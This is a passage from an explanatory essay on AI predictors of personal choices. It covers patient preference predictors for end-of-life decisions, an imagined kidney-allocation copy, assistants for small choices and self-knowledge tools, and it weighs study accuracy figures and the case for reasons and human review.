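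A machine that printed "stop" or "continue" as Ruth would have seems well suited to substituted judgment, even if it gave no reasons. If Ruth would have refused the ventilator, that is a strong reason to switch it off, because the life at stake is hers. In kidney allocation, the fact that Ruth would have picked A gives B no reason to accept the result, because B may not share her values. Her kidney decisions would be little help in predicting her choice about the ventilator, since they concern what strangers should get, so the machine would need other data.

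### How accurately do relatives guess?

Relatives are not very good at predicting such choices, so Nora could guess wrong even if she knows her mother better than anyone. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and *surrogates*, the people who would decide for them. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in imagined situations, and their surrogates guessed their answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life.

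*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), which cites the same review, reports that surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* tabulates studies of decisions about people with cognitive impairment and gives a median of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. Still, random guessing would get half of all yes-or-no questions right. In one of the tabulated studies, from 1997, surrogates guessed better if they had heard the patient discuss their values with a researcher, so knowing someone's reasons may help predict their verdicts.

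### Predicting from similar people or from the patient's own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *Patient Preference Predictor* to help surrogates. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. If 80% of doctors of Ruth's age and religion said they would refuse a ventilator in her condition, the model might put the chance that she would refuse at 80%.

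Critics objected that this doesn't respect the patient as an individual. For example, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes partly to historical mistrust. A predictor that used race might therefore predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation even if he doesn't share that mistrust.

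In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed the P4, a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and past treatment decisions.

Nobody appears to have tested either kind of predictor on patients who had actually lost the ability to decide. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say that they haven't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They add that any predictor would be hard to check, because an unconscious patient can't confirm the answer and illness may have changed the views of one who recovers. They suggest comparing predictions with what people say shortly before they lose capacity.

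*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) comes closest to a test so far. It used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on data that health records are likely to contain, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. As with the kidney copies, it is hard to tell how much of this accuracy comes from capturing individual differences without knowing how accurate it would be to predict the majority's answer for everyone.

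*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic patients. The researchers generated these patients' answers from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say such predictions were about 70% accurate. They add that the preferences in the data were similar, so it remained unclear whether a model could predict the choices of people whose preferences differ.

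Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a 2024 study that gave a language model interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer a social survey as each of them would. The model matched people's answers about 85% as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates manage, but the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would have matched 68% of the answers, which is about how well relatives do, though on different questions.

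### The right answer on the wrong grounds

Even a perfect predictor would not satisfy everyone. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024), who both later worked on the Swiss study, argue that respecting patients' autonomy means understanding and applying the reasoning behind their preferences. They say a correct prediction isn't enough, because it could be correct by chance. If Nora tossed a coin and it landed on the treatment Ruth would have wanted, Ruth would get her choice, but Nora would have paid no attention to Ruth's wishes.

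A reliable predictor based on people similar to Ruth is better than a coin, but even when it is right, its prediction still doesn't depend on what she herself thinks. If she had the same age, job and religion but the opposite view of ventilators, the prediction would be the same.

Starke and Jox also hold that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy. This seems to matter less if a human makes the final decision. An advance directive isn't an agent either, but doctors can respect a patient by following it. They could use a prediction in a similar way, although the patient wrote and signed the directive and never agreed to the prediction.

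One reply is that a personalised predictor does depend on the patient, because it learns from her own words and choices. Earp and colleagues add that Nora can respect her mother's refusal without knowing why she would refuse treatment. If a grandfather doesn't want treatment when his chance of recovery is below 25%, it helps to know this even if nobody understands why he chose that threshold. Some preferences may not come from reasoning, and relatives often don't know a patient's reasons either.

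This is a good reply to the claim that substituted judgment always requires reasons. But reasons can still affect the answer. Suppose Ruth would refuse a ventilator because she couldn't bear to live without being able to talk to Nora, and the doctors now expect Ruth's speech to return within months. If Nora knows her mother's reason, she can see that it may no longer apply, whereas the word "stop" alone leaves her hoping that the machine's answer reflects the prognosis.

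To answer the objection, the personal data must also affect the verdict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* shows that a language model can have personal data and hardly use it. Giving language models 20 of a person's kidney decisions did little or nothing to improve their predictions of that person's other decisions, but a small neural network fitted to the same 20 was right about 82% of the time. If the P4 had the same weakness, it might rely on what people generally write about ventilators, and no one could tell from the word "stop" on the screen whether it was based on Ruth's emails or on what strangers wrote.

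Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns this into a dilemma. If the patient's records contain clear evidence of her wishes, her family would do better to read it directly. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and present the result as personal. Fine-tuning also discards the context of a remark, such as whether it was a joke. Marchegiani imagines Alice, who for most of her life belonged to a church that forbids withdrawing life support from paralysed people. She recently told a friend she had doubts, but still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably output the old view because it appears more often.

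Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources. Earp and colleagues want something similar from the P4 itself, which could support its prediction by citing an email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain state. If the P4 cited such an email from Nora's mother, Nora could check that it exists. She still wouldn't know whether it had influenced the prediction, but she might not need to, because the email is evidence of what her mother wanted either way.

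The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, though. Suppose Ruth had answered 200 questions that each traded a longer life against pain or disability. No single answer would be much evidence about the ventilator, and Nora couldn't work out her mother's priorities by reading all 200, but fitting a model to them might reveal those priorities. Searching for statements also involves judgment. In Marchegiani's sample output, the tool lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, but many people want doctors to do everything to save them and to use their organs if that fails. Nora could at least see evidence like this and disagree about what it means.

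Earp and colleagues also say that the P4 should find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, rather than simply predict his choice. A man with a morbid fear of needles might always have refused injections, but they don't think his doctors should withhold intravenous drugs once he is unconscious. A copy that was trained on his refusals and gives no reasons would reproduce the effect of his fear. To correct for this, someone would have to know why he refused, so even substituted judgment requires more than such a copy can provide.

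Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that the P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well. This use avoids most of these problems. Ruth could read "refuse ventilation after a severe stroke", cross it out if it was wrong, and sign the rest. The draft wouldn't need to include reasons, because she could check it against her own reasons, and by signing it she would make the decisions herself.

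### Small choices

Donati and colleagues have in mind software assistants that would handle matters such as turning down the thermostat. If Ruth's assistant makes the house too cold, she can turn the heating back up. Reading an explanation of each adjustment would take her longer than correcting the occasional mistake, and each correction gives the assistant another example to learn from.

But Ruth can only correct mistakes she notices, and small choices can add up. Suppose the assistant also answers her invitations and declines most of her cousin's because Ruth is usually tired on Sundays. Each refusal is trivial, but after a year the cousin stops inviting her. A monthly summary such as "declined nine invitations from your cousin, all for Sundays" would let Ruth spot the pattern without a reason for every choice. The cousin might also want an explanation, which makes this choice different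 from the thermostat setting.

### Asking a copy about oneself

A person could also consult a copy of themselves. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose fine-tuning a language model on someone's writing and records so that it can tell them about their values. Two of them, Giubilini and Savulescu, had earlier proposed the adviser that Liu and colleagues criticised for assuming that values stay fixed. They now accept this was a weakness, and want the new system to track how a user's values change.

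The idea is that people learn about themselves partly by observing what they do. In one example, a woman named Alex cares deeply about her family but has started a job with long hours and frequent travel. The system could follow her calendar and email and point out that she is visiting her parents less and less often and now seems to put her career ahead of her family. She could then decide whether she wants to become that sort of person.

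Giubilini and colleagues want this system to state how confident it is, which factors it relied on and how much weight it gave each, so that users can reject its description of them. They stress that their contribution is only theoretical and that nobody has tested language models for this purpose.

A copy without reasons wouldn't wrong anyone in Ruth's case, but it would be a poor guide to her values. She could still learn something from it. If she picked B and the copy printed "A", she might look at the files again and realise that she had been tired, or that she no longer cared so much about dependents. She would also be free to disagree with it. But she wouldn't learn from the letter that working hours had been influencing her verdicts for a year, which is the kind of thing she would most want to know.

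Adding reasons is also risky, because Ruth might accept a false account of herself, as many people in the park did with their switched answers. Giubilini and colleagues mention a worry that such a system could create self-fulfilling prophecies. If it told Alex that her career now mattered most to her, she might start to live as if it did.

### Conditions for doing without reasons

Missing reasons matter less when the person copied is also the person affected, because nobody has to live under someone else's values. They also matter less when the stakes are low or the choice is easy to reverse, because mistakes do little harm. The same is true when someone who can give reasons reviews the result, because that person can catch errors and answer for the decision.

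| Use | Is the person copied the one affected? | Are the stakes low, or is the choice reversible? | Does someone who can give reasons review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on Ruth's ventilator | Yes | No | Yes, if Nora and the doctors weigh the prediction against other evidence |
| Adjusting Ruth's thermostat | Yes, if she lives alone | Yes | Ruth can, if she notices |
| Telling Ruth about her own values | Yes | Usually, since she still makes the choice | Yes, Ruth |
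| Choosing between kidney patients | No | No | Only if Amir or a colleague judges the case for themselves |

A thermostat hardly needs a reviewer because the stakes are so low, but the decision about Ruth's ventilator does, even though the prediction concerns her own wishes, because she can't object if the machine gets them wrong. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for others, 21 of whom supported using predictors. But they wanted surrogates to control the decision process, and some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny patients expensive care. If Ruth woke up and could take part, her own account should replace the prediction. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends this for any patient who can participate, since old choices and digital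 traces may not reflect what that person now wants.

Ruth's kidney copy meets these conditions much less well. It decides about other people, and once A has the kidney, nobody can give it to B. Making the copy more accurate wouldn't change either fact. Whether it is good enough therefore depends on Amir really reviewing its verdicts.

Starke and Jox doubt that human review would continue once a hospital knew that the machine predicted better than relatives do, because surrogates wouldn't feel able, or be allowed, to overrule it. Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose not to use the P4 and that hospitals should make humans responsible for the decision. They concede that people might still feel pressure to defer to it, and would start with small trials that measure that pressure. A newcomer like Amir could feel just as much pressure.

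The hospital could reduce that pressure by having Amir read both files and write down his choice and his reasons before he sees the letter. On the figures used earlier, he and the copy would disagree on about 34 of every 100 pairs. In those cases a second committee member could read the files, also without seeing the letter, and discuss the choice with him before the hospital offered anyone the kidney. If B then asked them why A came first, they could give him their own reasons.

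If they concluded that A and B had equally strong claims, they should toss a coin instead of letting the copy break the tie.
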